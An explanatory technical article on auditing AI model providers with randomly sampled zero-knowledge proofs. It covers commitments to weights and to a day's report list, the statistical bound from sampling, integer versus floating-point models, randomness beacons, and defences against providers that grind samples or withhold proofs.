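# Auditing AI model inference with sampled zero-knowledge proofs: statistical guarantees and proving costs

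## What a sampled audit of model inference is

Companies that run large machine-learning models mostly keep them on their own computers and sell access. Customers, regulators and business partners can't see which model produced an answer, so they have to take the company's word for it. A sampled audit tests the company's claim. The company keeps a record of every request, and an outside party picks some of the records at random. For each one, the company must supply a cryptographic proof that the model it named gives the recorded output on the recorded input. The proof reveals nothing about the model's internal numbers. From a few hundred such proofs, the outside party can draw a statistical conclusion about a whole day's records, nearly all of which are unchecked.

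### Provider, auditor and report

The company is the *provider* and the outside party is the *auditor*, which could be a regulator, a large customer, or a firm that one of them hires. The auditor does not trust the provider and is not allowed to see the model. A *report* is the provider's record that a named model produced a given output on a given input. A report is *false* if the agreed computation gives a different output on that input.

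A trained model consists of a fixed procedure and a large set of numbers, called *weights*, that were set during training. *Inference* is using the model to compute an output from a new input. Language models process and generate text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A *forward pass* is one run of the calculation through all the layers of the network, and a language model usually runs one for each token it generates.

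Providers can save money by deviating from what they advertise. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways to do this: running a smaller model at busy hours, using coarser number formats than advertised, skipping layers, cutting a conversation short before the model reads it, reducing the budget for hidden reasoning, and reusing an old answer for a similar request. Song judges that none of these can be detected from the visible text alone if the provider does it only occasionally. Providers can also make false reports unintentionally. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, list bugs in the serving code alongside laziness and malice, and Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017), in *SafetyNets*, add malware that alters results on the provider's machines. The audit counts all of these as false reports, whatever the cause. A wrong answer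 from the model does not by itself make a report false. If the model misreads a photograph and the provider faithfully records the misreading, the report is true.

The main obstacle to auditing a model by rerunning it on the same input and comparing outputs is that the weights are secret. Texas A&M's *Researchers develop new protocols to validate integrity of machine learning models* (2021), an account of early work in the field, reports that models have become critical intellectual property that companies cannot release. The inputs are often private too, because they contain customers' data and may include undisclosed instructions that the provider adds to each request. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so a faithful rerun would also need the random numbers from the original run. Song points out that rerunning works well for a verifier who has the weights, the full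 text and those random numbers, but that the client of a closed model never has all three.

Rerunning also takes compute, and Lim and Yong (2026) observe in *Seal, Then Sample* that repeating a whole inference defeats much of the purpose of having somebody else run it. This is the weakest objection to rerunning when the auditor only samples, because anyone with hardware large enough to hold the model can easily rerun a few hundred requests out of a million. Proofs are therefore useful mainly when the weights or prompts must be kept secret from the auditor. An auditor with lawful access to both would usually do better to rerun the sample.

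### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Two cryptographic tools replace access to the model. The first is the *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes it as a way to lock something large, such as a matrix of weights, into a short string. The owner cannot change the data afterwards, but can open the commitment at chosen positions and show that the data there matches the fingerprint. In an audit, the provider makes one commitment to the weights and another to the list of reports.

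The second tool is the *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other is green. Ben is red-green colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He takes one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, and brings them out. Ana has to say whether he swapped them. She can always tell if the balls differ in colour, but if they are the same, she can only guess and has a 1 in 2 chance of being right each time. If she were bluffing, her chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give Ben strong evidence that the balls differ, without showing him which one is red.

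The example has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true statement succeeds, as Ana does when the colours differ. *Soundness* means that a prover with a false statement fails, except with a small probability called the *soundness error*. In the example, this is one half after one round and about one in a million after twenty. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

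In an audit the provider plays Ana's part and the statement is about arithmetic. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write the model as a function f with weights θ, the input as x and the reported output as ŷ. The auditor knows x, ŷ and the commitment to the weights. The provider proves that it holds some θ which matches the commitment and for which

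f_θ(x) − ŷ = 0.

Without the commitment, a provider could prove only that *some* set of weights gives ŷ on x, which is nearly worthless because such weights exist for almost any answer. If the auditor may not see the prompts either, the provider can also hide x and prove the same relation about an input that matches a published fingerprint. Kang and colleagues described these combinations of hidden and public data and measured the case where both the input and the weights are hidden.

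Ana and Ben need many rounds of questions, but most proof systems for machine learning pack the whole exchange into a single file that the auditor can check alone at any time. According to Xia and colleagues, checking a proof takes from milliseconds to seconds, while making one can take many minutes on expensive hardware. If proving an inference took as little computation as running it, the provider could attach a proof to every answer and nobody would need to sample.

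### Two sources of doubt

Suppose a provider reports 1,000,000 requests in one day. The day is the *audit window*, the period for which the auditor draws one sample and states one conclusion. The auditor draws n reports, and each is a *check*, for which the provider must supply a valid proof. Even if all n proofs arrive and are valid, the auditor can still be wrong about the day in two separate ways.

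One possibility is that a sampled report was false and the provider still got a proof of it accepted. The proof system's soundness error bounds the probability of this, and designers can make it as small as they like by using more computation. Ghodsi and colleagues put the soundness error of SafetyNets, an early system, below 1 in 2³⁰, or roughly one in a billion. With 300 such proofs, the chance that any false one is accepted is under one in three million.

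A figure like that covers only the mathematics. It holds only if the software encodes the right equations, nobody can break the commitments, and, for many systems, somebody generated the public parameters honestly. Lim and Yong report that they measured their prototype with test parameters, and that whoever generates such parameters may know a secret that would let them cheat. Auditors have more reason to worry that one of these assumptions is false than about the one-in-a-billion chance.

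The other way the audit can be wrong is that the sample misses every false report from that day. Cryptography can't reduce this risk. If 10,000 of the million reports are false (a *false-report rate* of 1%), the probability of missing all of them is about 37% with 100 checks, about 5% with 300, and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000. If only 100 reports are false, 300 checks miss them all about 97% of the time.

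Lim and Yong put the two together in one expression. Let q be the chance that the sample misses everything false, and ε the total chance that the proof system lets a false statement through. The probability that the auditor accepts a bad batch is then at most

q + ε.

Lim and Yong state that a stronger proof does not change the chance that the bad item is never selected. Their batch is the sequence of steps within a single inference, but the same reasoning applies to a day's reports. With 300 checks and a false-report rate of 1%, q is about 0.05 and ε is below 0.0000003. Making the proof system a thousand times sounder would make no noticeable difference to the auditor, whereas doubling the number of checks would reduce q to about 0.0024.

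The auditor chooses only n, the number of checks, using ordinary sampling statistics. Kang and colleagues noted that the n needed for a given bound on the false-report rate does not depend on the size of the batch. Three hundred checks give the same bound on the rate for a hundred million requests as for one million. However, a 1% bound allows up to a million false reports in the larger batch, compared with ten thousand in the smaller one.

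In principle, completeness guarantees that a provider with a true report can prove it, but Song disputes that this holds in practice. Existing systems prove inference for a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic, while providers serve customers with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. The two versions can produce different outputs on long texts or where two tokens are nearly tied, and an honest provider then has an output that it cannot prove. Whether such an output makes the report false depends on what the provider committed to report.

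### The procedure from registration to conclusion

For the provider with a million requests a day, one audit runs as follows.

1. The provider registers the model. It publishes a commitment to the weights, along with the exact rules of arithmetic, in whole or fixed-point numbers, to which every later proof will refer. The result is the *registered model*. Lim and Yong give the task of tying a model's name to its commitment to a separate party, the registrar. If the provider does it alone, they warn, somebody else must still check the model's identity, because a commitment fixes particular weights and has no bearing on what the marketing department calls them.
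2. At the end of the day the provider commits to the complete list of 1,000,000 reports. From then on it can neither add, drop nor edit one without detection.
3. The auditor draws the sample. It issues a *challenge*, a random value that the provider could not have known earlier and that determines which n reports to check. The order of these two steps is essential. A provider that knew the sample before it fixed the list could put honest reports in the sampled places and false ones everywhere else.
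4. The provider produces a proof for each sampled report. The customers have had their answers for hours by now, so slow proving delays the audit and nothing else. The rules must say what happens if a proof fails to arrive, or the provider could escape by declining to prove exactly the reports that are false. In the scheme of Kang and colleagues the provider forfeits a deposit. The simplest rule for an audit is to treat a missing proof as a failed check.
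5. The auditor verifies each proof against the two commitments, on an ordinary computer and without the weights.
6. The auditor states a bound. After 300 valid proofs out of 300 it can say that, had 1% or more of the day's reports been false, so clean a sample would have turned up at most about 5% of the time.

That last statement does not give a 95% probability that the false-report rate is below 1%, because any such probability would also depend on how likely the auditor thought cheating was before the audit. If a proof fails, the auditor has no bound to state and instead needs to find out what happened to that report and how many others are like it.

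### Where the idea came from, and where it stands

In 2017, Ghodsi and colleagues presented SafetyNets, to their knowledge the first method for proving that an untrusted server had run a neural network correctly, though the client in their scheme knew the model. A 2020 paper by Yupeng Zhang's group showed how to keep the model secret for decision trees, and *ezDPS* (Wang and Hoang, 2023) credits it with starting the study of zero-knowledge machine learning. *zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) extended this secrecy to neural networks for images.

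Kang and colleagues then combined proofs with sampling. They estimated that bounding tampering at 1% would add about 4% to the price of a million image classifications, generously assuming that a commercial vision model would cost no more to prove than the very small one they tested. Later designs also sample parts of each inference. In *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for evaluating data before purchase, the prover commits to every intermediate result and then proves a random selection of inputs and layers. The parties can set the chance of detection, for example between 80% and 95%. Lim and Yong applied this kind of sampled, layer-by-layer proof to a language model with 70 billion parameters, although their prototype omits the masking that would make it zero-knowledge.

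None of this is available as a product yet. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of tools for governing AI systems in use, found that none of the four vendors it examined offers zero-knowledge proofs of inference. It rated the technique as still requiring research and development because of the computation needed to produce proofs for the largest models. That rating applies to proving every output. An audit that requires proofs for only a few hundred outputs out of a million takes far less computation, provided that the provider can prove a single inference of its model at all.

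## Stating what is reported and what counts as false

A proof system can only check whether a set of equations has a solution, so someone has to translate the claim "our model gave this answer" into equations before the audit starts. That translation determines which reports count as false.

### The relation

Cryptographers write a claim of this kind as a *relation* between a public *statement* and a private *witness*. For the audit proof described earlier, the statement is the commitment C, the input x and the output y, and the witness is the weights W. The relation holds if

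W matches C and y = F(W, x),

where F is the whole procedure that leads from the input to the output. F must give the same y every time for the same W and x. If it could give two different outputs, an honest provider might record one and later be able to prove only the other. The registration therefore has to settle every detail on which two runs could differ. For a language model the main ones are rounding, tokenisation and the choice of each token.

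Suppose the registered model stores every number as a multiple of 1/16. A weight of 0.7 becomes 11 and an intermediate value of 0.3 becomes 5. Their product is 55 in units of 1/256, so the model divides by 16 and rounds to get back to units of 1/16. The result is 3, because 55/16 is about 3.4. The proof can express this step as

55 + 8 = 16q + r, where q and r are whole numbers and r is between 0 and 15.

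Adding 8, half of 16, makes the division round to the nearest whole number. The only solution is q = 3 and r = 15, so the provider cannot choose another result. A proof of a real model contains an enormous number of these small conditions. In *Sable*, which presents a system for proving exact inference, Solberg (2026) counts about 600 billion committed values for running one sequence of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters.

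The model receives numbers that stand for tokens, and two versions of a tokeniser can split the same sentence differently. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) assumes a public tokeniser and starts its proofs from the token numbers. An auditor who can see the text can then tokenise it and compare the numbers. If the provider adds hidden instructions to each request, the auditor can't do this, and the relation must also cover how the pieces of text are joined and tokenised.

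At each step, a language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. *Greedy decoding* picks the token with the highest score. Whole-number scores can tie, so the rules need to specify which of the tied tokens to pick. They also need to specify when the reply ends.

The registration has to cover much more than the weights. Song would include the number formats, the structure of the network, the tokeniser, the templates and hidden prompts, the rule for choosing tokens, and the stopping rule. Lim and Yong add the version of the proving software. If the provider changes any of these, it has to register a new version, and it has to state in each of the day's million reports which version the report refers to.

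### Three kinds of report

The simplest report identifies the model that answered. Auditors have also tried to identify the model by sending test questions and studying the replies. *Trust from afar*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this approach on variants of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A well-chosen mix of questions exposed some substitutions in a single challenge. But the paper concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out the possibility that a provider switches models when an audit begins. It proposes a zero-knowledge proof that ties each response to a committed model.

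South and colleagues point out that a proof made after the event shows that the provider has a model that matches the commitment and can produce y from x, but not that this model produced y at the time. If a cheaper model happened to give exactly the same answer, the report would still count as true. This seems acceptable, since the customer received the answer that the registered model would have given. A provider could regularly use a cheaper model without making false reports only if that model matched the registered one token for token on nearly every request.

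When a report is about the content of an answer, the proof has to cover the whole answer. According to Solberg, a proof in FlashProve, a proving system from Anthropic, checks only one token by default, the greedy choice after a given stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard, but Solberg notes that it accepts a reply cut short as a valid shorter reply. Sable's proofs cover every generated token and the stopping rule, so a provider can't save computation by ending replies early and still prove them. In a simulated service, Lim and Yong had the provider change the first token of an answer after constructing the proof, and the verifier rejected it. No proof of inference can establish whether the customer received the recorded answer or whether the provider recorded the request at all.

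The third kind of report is a score on a test set, such as "this model answers 92% of these questions correctly". For m questions xᵢ with correct answers tᵢ, the claim is

score = (number of questions for which F(W, xᵢ) = tᵢ) / m,

with the same committed W throughout. South and colleagues gave the first end-to-end demonstration of this for arbitrary kinds of model. They prove the model's output on each test item, attach the fingerprint of the weights to each proof, and publish the collection. Anyone can then check the proofs and work out the score. Their examples run from linear regression to a language model with only 250,000 parameters.

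Publishing the collection reveals every output, which a competitor could use to train an imitation. It also lets outsiders check things the provider did not mean to report, such as whether a face recognition model is less accurate for some groups of people. A provider that objects to either can instead make one more proof, showing that all the individual proofs are valid and that the score follows from them, and publish only the score. This takes more computation, and someone has to audit the scoring code. It is also much harder for tests in which the model writes a program, because the proof would have to cover running that program.

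South and colleagues prove every item, but an auditor could check a sample of the items instead. Suppose the provider commits to its outputs on 10,000 test questions and reports a score of 92%. Each false output can change the number of correct answers by at most one, so if at most 1% of the recorded outputs are false, the true score is between 91% and 93%. The 300 checks from the earlier example would therefore support the score to within one percentage point, with the same confidence.

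*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the idea to current language models. The provider commits to a model, the auditor then chooses the inputs, and the provider proves how well the model performs on them, as measured by the training objective. Xia and colleagues report results for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but the proofs cover only some of the operations in each run.

The provider should commit to the model before anyone draws the test data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model could be certified as over 99% accurate on a test set the provider knew in advance, yet score below 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

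### Why the proof is about an integer model

Language models normally run in *floating-point* arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the software and on how many requests they are handling together. Solberg concludes that floating-point inference is not a function of its inputs in the sense that a proof requires. The differences are tiny, but if one changes which token has the highest score, every later token can change too.

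The registered model therefore uses whole or fixed-point numbers. It is derived from the original by *quantisation*, which means choosing a scale for each group of numbers and rounding. The result differs from the model the provider trained, and how closely it follows the original must be measured.

Lim and Yong measured this for TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Their software first stored the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to, with 12 bits per number, or 4,096 possible values, which made the model write nonsense. They fixed this by keeping the residual stream at about 24 bits, which allows nearly 17 million values, and rounding more coarsely only around the operations that need narrower inputs. They could not raise the width to 16 bits everywhere because that exceeded a limit in the arithmetic.

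The comparison used 16 short prompts, with eight generated tokens each. Before the repair, the integer model matched the floating-point model's first token on 12% of the prompts and never reproduced a whole continuation. With the repair and the same calibration data, it matched the first token on 88% of the prompts and the whole continuation on 31%.

In a larger test, Lim and Yong gave the original model and the integer model the same 655 passages of Wikipedia text, each 512 tokens long, and compared their predictions of the next token at 334,705 positions. The models had the same top choice at 84.8% or 84.9% of positions, depending on which data Lim and Yong had used to set the scales. *Perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 8.5% higher for the integer model, and the share of tokens predicted correctly fell from 50.5% to 49.2%. The integer model is thus only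 a little worse than the original, even though their top choices differ about one time in seven. The original was run at 32-bit precision in the same software. Lim and Yong have no such figures for the 70-billion-parameter model on which they also tested their proofs.

Results for bigger models are similar. Solberg reports 86.3% agreement for the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, with perplexity 8.3% higher. FlashProve has better agreement. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model disagrees with the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

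### What the mismatch does to the word "false"

Suppose an honest provider serves the floating-point model, records its answers, and later has to prove them against the integer model. A long reply can match only if its first eight tokens match, which happened for 5 of 16 prompts (31%) in Lim and Yong's test. On that evidence, more than two thirds of the provider's million reports would be false by the strict definition, and most of the auditor's checks would fail. Sixteen prompts on a small model can't support a precise figure, and Lim and Yong warn against converting agreement at single positions into a probability for whole replies. But even at FlashProve's rate of disagreement, roughly one position in ten to fifteen, most replies of ordinary length would still fail to match.

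The auditor can't solve this by allowing a certain number of failures, because if honest providers fail most checks, a provider that secretly runs a smaller model looks much the same as an honest one. The mismatch also weakens secrecy. Song argues that whether a provider can produce a proof depends on hidden values inside the model, so each failure leaks a little information about them.

The cleanest remedy is to serve the registered integer model. The recorded answer then comes from the same function that the proof covers, so an honest provider can always prove it, and a false report means that something went wrong or somebody cheated. Agreement with the floating-point original then affects product quality but not whether a report is false. The provider should publish how closely the two models agree, and customers can judge whether the quality is acceptable. The loss of quality may be small.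 Solberg found that the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

However, providers would have to change how they run their models. Xia and colleagues list exact agreement across different hardware as an open problem, and Lim and Yong found that outputs can differ even on a single machine. When they repeated inferences of a fixed model on the same input on a graphics processor, 4 of 20 repetitions gave different tokens from the first run. They attribute this to floating-point steps remaining in the calculation, but have not found which ones. When they packed several requests into one run, a request's answer could also depend on its place in the pack, so the claim has to include the layout too.

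Speed is another obstacle. Their integer version of a 70-billion-parameter model took about 13.5 hours on ordinary processors to run one inference with room for just eight tokens. Solberg built an engine that serves Sable's integer model on a graphics processor, which suggests the slowness comes from the prototype rather than from integer arithmetic itself.

A provider that wants to keep serving in floating point has to accept a different definition of "false". It could rerun each sampled request with the integer model and prove that every served token was among that model's likely choices. The auditor would then need to know how often honest answers fail this test and how often a cheaper model's answers pass it. Lim and Yong mention this kind of replay and leave it as an open design question. Song instead proposes proving the floating-point run itself to within stated rounding errors.

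### Replies that depend on chance

Most chat services turn the scores into probabilities and draw each token at random, rather than using greedy decoding. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.1, the software draws a number u between 0 and 1. It answers "yes" if u is below 0.6, "no" if u is from 0.6 up to 0.9, and "maybe" otherwise. With u = 0.72, the answer is "no".

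If the claim leaves u out, the provider can defend any of the three answers by choosing a suitable u afterwards. A proof would then show only that the registered model gives the answer some chance, and a smaller model's replies would often meet that standard too. The random numbers therefore have to be part of the statement. Software usually generates them all from one starting value, the *seed* r, so the claim becomes

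y = F(W, x, r),

and F is again an ordinary function with one output.

The provider must not be able to choose the seed either, or it could try many seeds and keep the reply that suits it. In Sable, the seed comes from a *nonce*, a one-off number that the client sends with the request. In Song's design, the provider also commits to a secret key for generating random numbers at the time it registers the model. The provider adds its own nonce too, and Song explicitly leaves open the possibility that it tries several nonces. In both designs, each report has to store the nonces and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.

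Proofs of replies generated by sampling are still uncommon. Lim and Yong's registered models use only greedy decoding, and Solberg reports that FlashProve does not check sampling. A provider that generates replies by sampling but can prove only greedy ones would have the same difficulty as one that serves in floating point.

### What the commitment to the weights leaves open

A commitment identifies a model's weights, not its product name, so someone has to check at registration, separately from all later proofs, that the weights are those of the advertised model.

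For a model with public weights, anyone can do the check by converting the weights and recomputing the commitment. This works only if the conversion gives everyone the same result. Solberg supplies a program for Sable that always produces the same integer model from the same published weights.

Ordinary practice is far from that standard. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None recorded enough for an outsider to recreate the compressed file from the full-precision weights. In a trial on four of the collections, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published information. When they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the number format of each part, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on one type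 of processor. A digital signature on the original weights therefore does not identify the version that runs. The registration also needs to include the conversion recipe, the data used to set the scales, and the conversion software.

Outsiders can't repeat the conversion if the weights are secret. An inspector bound to confidentiality could watch it once, and daily audits would then need no access to the weights. Another option is to prove the model's test scores. South and colleagues use the same fingerprint of the weights for the test results and for later answers, so a customer can check that both came from the same model. For many customers this is more useful than the model's name, although the score covers only the abilities tested.

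Xia and colleagues note that a valid proof does not show that the committed weights do the work expected of a model of that size. The commitment does not show this either.

### Errors in the encoded statement

A valid proof can accompany a false report if the encoded equations do not express the intended claim, however small the soundness error. In the rounding example, suppose a programmer forgets the condition that r is between 0 and 15. The equation 63 = 16q + r then has many solutions, including q = 2 with r = 31, and the provider can choose any of them.

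A subtler error comes from the proof system's arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around to zero when they reach a large prime, about 2.1 billion in Sable. An equation can hold in this arithmetic even though it is false for ordinary whole numbers, so the programmer has to show that no value grows large enough to wrap around. Solberg proves this for each type of operation in Sable, and that each operation has exactly one valid result.

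In November 2026, Xia and colleagues reported that a refactored version of the public code for zkLLM, a 2024 system for proving large language model inference, accepted a run with altered weights. They were measuring ways to speed up the code, and before timing each version they confirmed that it accepted an honest run and rejected shortened inputs, corrupted intermediate values and shortened weight files. But the code did not tie the values of the weights to the claim, so a provider using it could register one model and prove the answers of another. Xia and colleagues describe this as a limitation of the code base they used, and their finding does not show a flaw in the published zkLLM protocol.

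More checks would not have helped, because every proof has the same gap. An auditor with 1,000 valid proofs from this software would know no more about which weights the provider used than an auditor with ten.

Lim and Yong found a less serious gap in their own prototype. Its equations for *normalisation*, a step that rescales the numbers between layers, accept a small range of results instead of a single one. Nobody has shown that every result in this range leads to the same tokens, so the prototype's proofs establish slightly less than y = F(W, x).

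Formal verification helps with part of this. Solberg reports that FlashProve comes with computer-checked proofs that its protocol is sound, but that its developers have only tested the programs that implement it. Tests on honest runs can't reveal a missing condition, because honest runs satisfy it anyway. Auditors should therefore also try the software on a model whose weights they know, change one item of the claim at a time, including a single weight, and confirm that the verifier rejects each altered version.

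## Fixing the records before drawing the sample

Under the audit procedure, the provider must commit to all 1,000,000 of the day's reports before the challenge exists. This order protects the auditor only if the provider cannot predict the challenge or repeat the draw.

### Committing to the list

The usual way to commit to a long list is with a *Merkle tree*. It uses a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes. Nobody knows how to find two inputs that produce the same string.

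Suppose the day had only eight reports. The provider hashes each one, which gives h₁ to h₈. It then hashes neighbouring values in pairs, which leaves four values, and repeats this until one value, the *root*, remains. Changing any report changes the root. The provider publishes only the root and the number of reports.

If the auditor later asks for report 6, the provider supplies it with three hashes: h₅, h₇₈ (which covers reports 7 and 8) and h₁₂₃₄. The auditor hashes the report to get h₆ and computes

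h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆), then h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈), then H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈).

If the last value equals the published root, this report was sixth in the list when the provider published the root. Doubling the list adds only one hash, so for a million reports the provider supplies 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If the auditor isn't allowed to read the report, the provider can include this calculation in the zero-knowledge proof.

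Many prompts are short enough to guess, so anyone who saw h₅ could hash likely prompts and answers until one matched. The provider prevents this by adding a secret random number, called a *salt*, to each report before hashing it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses salts in this way in NoCherry, a protocol for auditing samples of private data. In NoCherry, the data's owner signs the whole list of salted hashes instead of building a tree. The list takes 67 bytes per item, so the day's million reports would need a manageable 67 megabytes.

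### The challenge

The simplest challenge is a random number that the auditor picks after receiving the root. This is enough to convince the auditor, but customers who read the auditor's conclusion have to trust that it didn't tell the provider the number in advance. Karamuk and colleagues object to single auditors for this reason.

A *randomness beacon*, a public service that publishes a new random value on a schedule, removes the need for that trust. NoCherry uses drand, a network whose members jointly produce a value every three seconds. Nobody can predict or steer the values unless enough members collude. The provider and the auditor agree beforehand on which value to use, such as the first one after 1 a.m.

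Some beacons are easier to manipulate than drand. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) describes how the party computing the value might try many starting points and publish only a result that suits it, or withhold an inconvenient result to force a rerun. Drand's members can't choose between values because each round has only one valid value.

The parties then combine the beacon value with the commitment. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a scheme for auditing how models are trained, gives a formula for this. Simplified for a list of reports, it is

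seed = H(root, beacon value).

Two providers that use the same beacon value therefore get different samples.

The auditor also needs evidence that the provider submitted the root before the beacon value appeared. Lim and Yong point out that a timestamp on the beacon value alone does not show when the provider's commitment became binding. In NoCherry, the provider sends its commitment to several independent servers, and each returns a signed receipt showing when it arrived. A server rejects any commitment that arrives less than a second before the chosen beacon value is due. The auditor is protected as long as at least one of the servers it relies on is honest and the beacon is sound.

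NoCherry normally makes its selection using a beacon value that appears only a few seconds after the owner signs the commitment, so network delays can lead to refusals. A daily audit can allow more time. The provider could submit the root by 12:30 a.m. for a 1 a.m. beacon value, which leaves time to reach a server that is temporarily down.

### From the challenge to the sample

Anyone who has the seed must be able to compute the same sample. One way is to number the reports from 0 to 999,999 and hash the seed together with a counter: H(seed, 1), H(seed, 2) and so on. The first 20 bits of each hash give a number between 0 and 1,048,575. The auditor skips numbers above 999,999 and reports it has already drawn, and stops when it has 300 reports. This takes about 315 hashes on average, and every set of 300 reports is equally likely.

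Programmers often avoid skipping the large numbers by dividing each number by the length of the list and using the remainder, but this can favour some reports. With eight equally likely values, 0 to 7, and five reports, the remainders 0, 1 and 2 each come up twice as often as 3 and 4, so a provider would put its false reports in places 3 and 4. Lim and Yong's prototype does use remainders, but it starts from 64-bit numbers, so the chances of picking any two of a million reports would differ by only about one part in 18 trillion.

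NoCherry can also select each item independently with a fixed probability. With a probability of 0.0003 per report, the sample would contain 300 reports on average, but on most days it would contain between about 265 and 335. A fixed sample size makes the proving work easier to plan.

### Why the provider must get only one draw

Computing the seed from the root alone, without the beacon, could let a cheat try different roots until one gave a favorable sample. Cryptographers use this method, the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*, to turn an exchange of questions and answers into a single proof file. It works there because a cheat's chance of success is so small that even an enormous number of attempts would not help. The chance that a sample misses every false report (q in the first section) is usually much larger.

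A provider that can compute the sample by itself can change one salt, which changes the root and therefore the sample, and repeat this until the sample contains no false reports. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, so the provider needs 1/q attempts on average. With a false-report rate of 1%, that is about 20 attempts for 300 checks and about 23,000 for 1,000 checks. In the second case, each attempt takes only about a thousand hashes, so a laptop would finish in well under a minute. The provider can then supply a valid proof for every report in the sample.

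Lim and Yong tried this attack on their own system, which samples pieces of a single inference. They falsified a value inside a run of GPT-2, which made two of 25 pieces invalid, and let the attacker search for a sample of ten pieces that avoided both. The expected number of attempts was 2.86. Over 200 trials, the search took 3.00 attempts on average and at most 16, at about 12.5 milliseconds each. They then fixed the commitment before supplying the challenge. Over 2,000 different challenges, the sample missed both invalid pieces 33.9% of the time, close to the 35% expected for a single draw.

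Even with a beacon, the provider could retry by lodging several versions of the list before the beacon value appears, then showing the auditor only the one with a harmless sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for a sample of 100 from 1,000 items, ten of them bad. The bad items escape with a probability of 0.35 if there is one list and 0.88 if there are five. In the running example, a provider that lodged 20 versions would raise its chance of escaping detection from 5% to about 63%.

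Lim and Yong give rules against such retries for the audit of a single request. For a day's list of reports they amount to the following:

- An independent service accepts exactly one root for each provider and audit window, before any challenge exists, and rejects duplicates.
- The challenge is either a fresh random number from the auditor or a beacon value that the parties named in advance. The provider must not choose which beacon value to use.
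- The auditor checks the order of events for itself, without relying on the provider's account.
- A retry, for example after a crash, keeps the original root and challenge. Reopening the window under another name must not lead to a new draw.
- The service records missed deadlines.

Lim and Yong's software separates the commitment from the proof but leaves the registration service to whoever deploys it, while NoCherry includes one. Each commitment in NoCherry has a name, and a server accepts only one commitment per name. Here the name could combine the provider's signing key, the words "daily audit" and the date. If the auditor fixes the name in advance and requires a receipt from every server in a fixed set, one honest server is enough to prevent a second valid commitment under that name.

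The provider learns the sample as soon as the beacon value appears, so it could still try to avoid an unfavorable one by claiming that a server had failed and asking to start again under a new name. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the auditor query the servers directly for a signed commitment under the agreed name. If any server has one, the audit uses it. However, a genuine server failure makes the audit fail, because the provider is not allowed to repeat it.

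### Missing and late proofs

A provider with one draw can still decline to prove the reports that would expose it. If 1% of a day's reports are false, a sample of 300 contains three false reports on average. Suppose the provider blames a machine crash for those three missing proofs and supplies 297 valid ones. If the auditor accepts this as a clean sample of 297, it will state a bound of about 1% on the false-report rate, which is correct only by luck. If 30% of the reports were false, the same provider would supply about 210 valid proofs, and the auditor would state a bound of about 1.4%.

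To get a valid bound, the auditor must count every sampled report with a missing proof as false. Drawing replacements doesn't help, because the provider can also decline to prove any replacement that is false. For a sample of 300, the 95% bound on the false-report rate is about 1% with no proofs missing, 2.6% with three missing, and 5.6% with ten missing. The parties can also agree that a single missing proof fails the audit.

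Other work on verification is similarly strict. In NoCherry, the audit fails if the owner does not reveal a selected item. Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system for checking AI agreements between rival states. Under it, a party that cannot produce the data behind a selected hash fails the challenge outright. If the party produces the data but a rerun gives a different output, an investigation follows, because the cause could be technical. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that inspectors could presume that a refusal to cooperate hides a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement could also make the refusal itself a violation.

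A late proof is less suspicious than a missing one, because extra time does not help a provider prove a false statement. Extending the deadline for the same report does not weaken the bound. The audit still needs a final deadline, or a provider could call a missing proof late forever. This deadline can be generous, because no customer is waiting for the proof. Until it passes, the provider has to keep the input, salt and random numbers for every report. If it loses them for a sampled report, the check fails even if the report was true.

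### Requests that never reach the list

All of this applies only to the reports on the list. If the provider served 1,200,000 requests and left 200,000 false reports off the list, every proof would be valid even though one in six answers was false. Checking more of the listed reports would not reveal the omission. Karamuk and colleagues state the same limit for NoCherry, and mention that election auditors use a separate compliance audit to establish that the set of ballots is complete.

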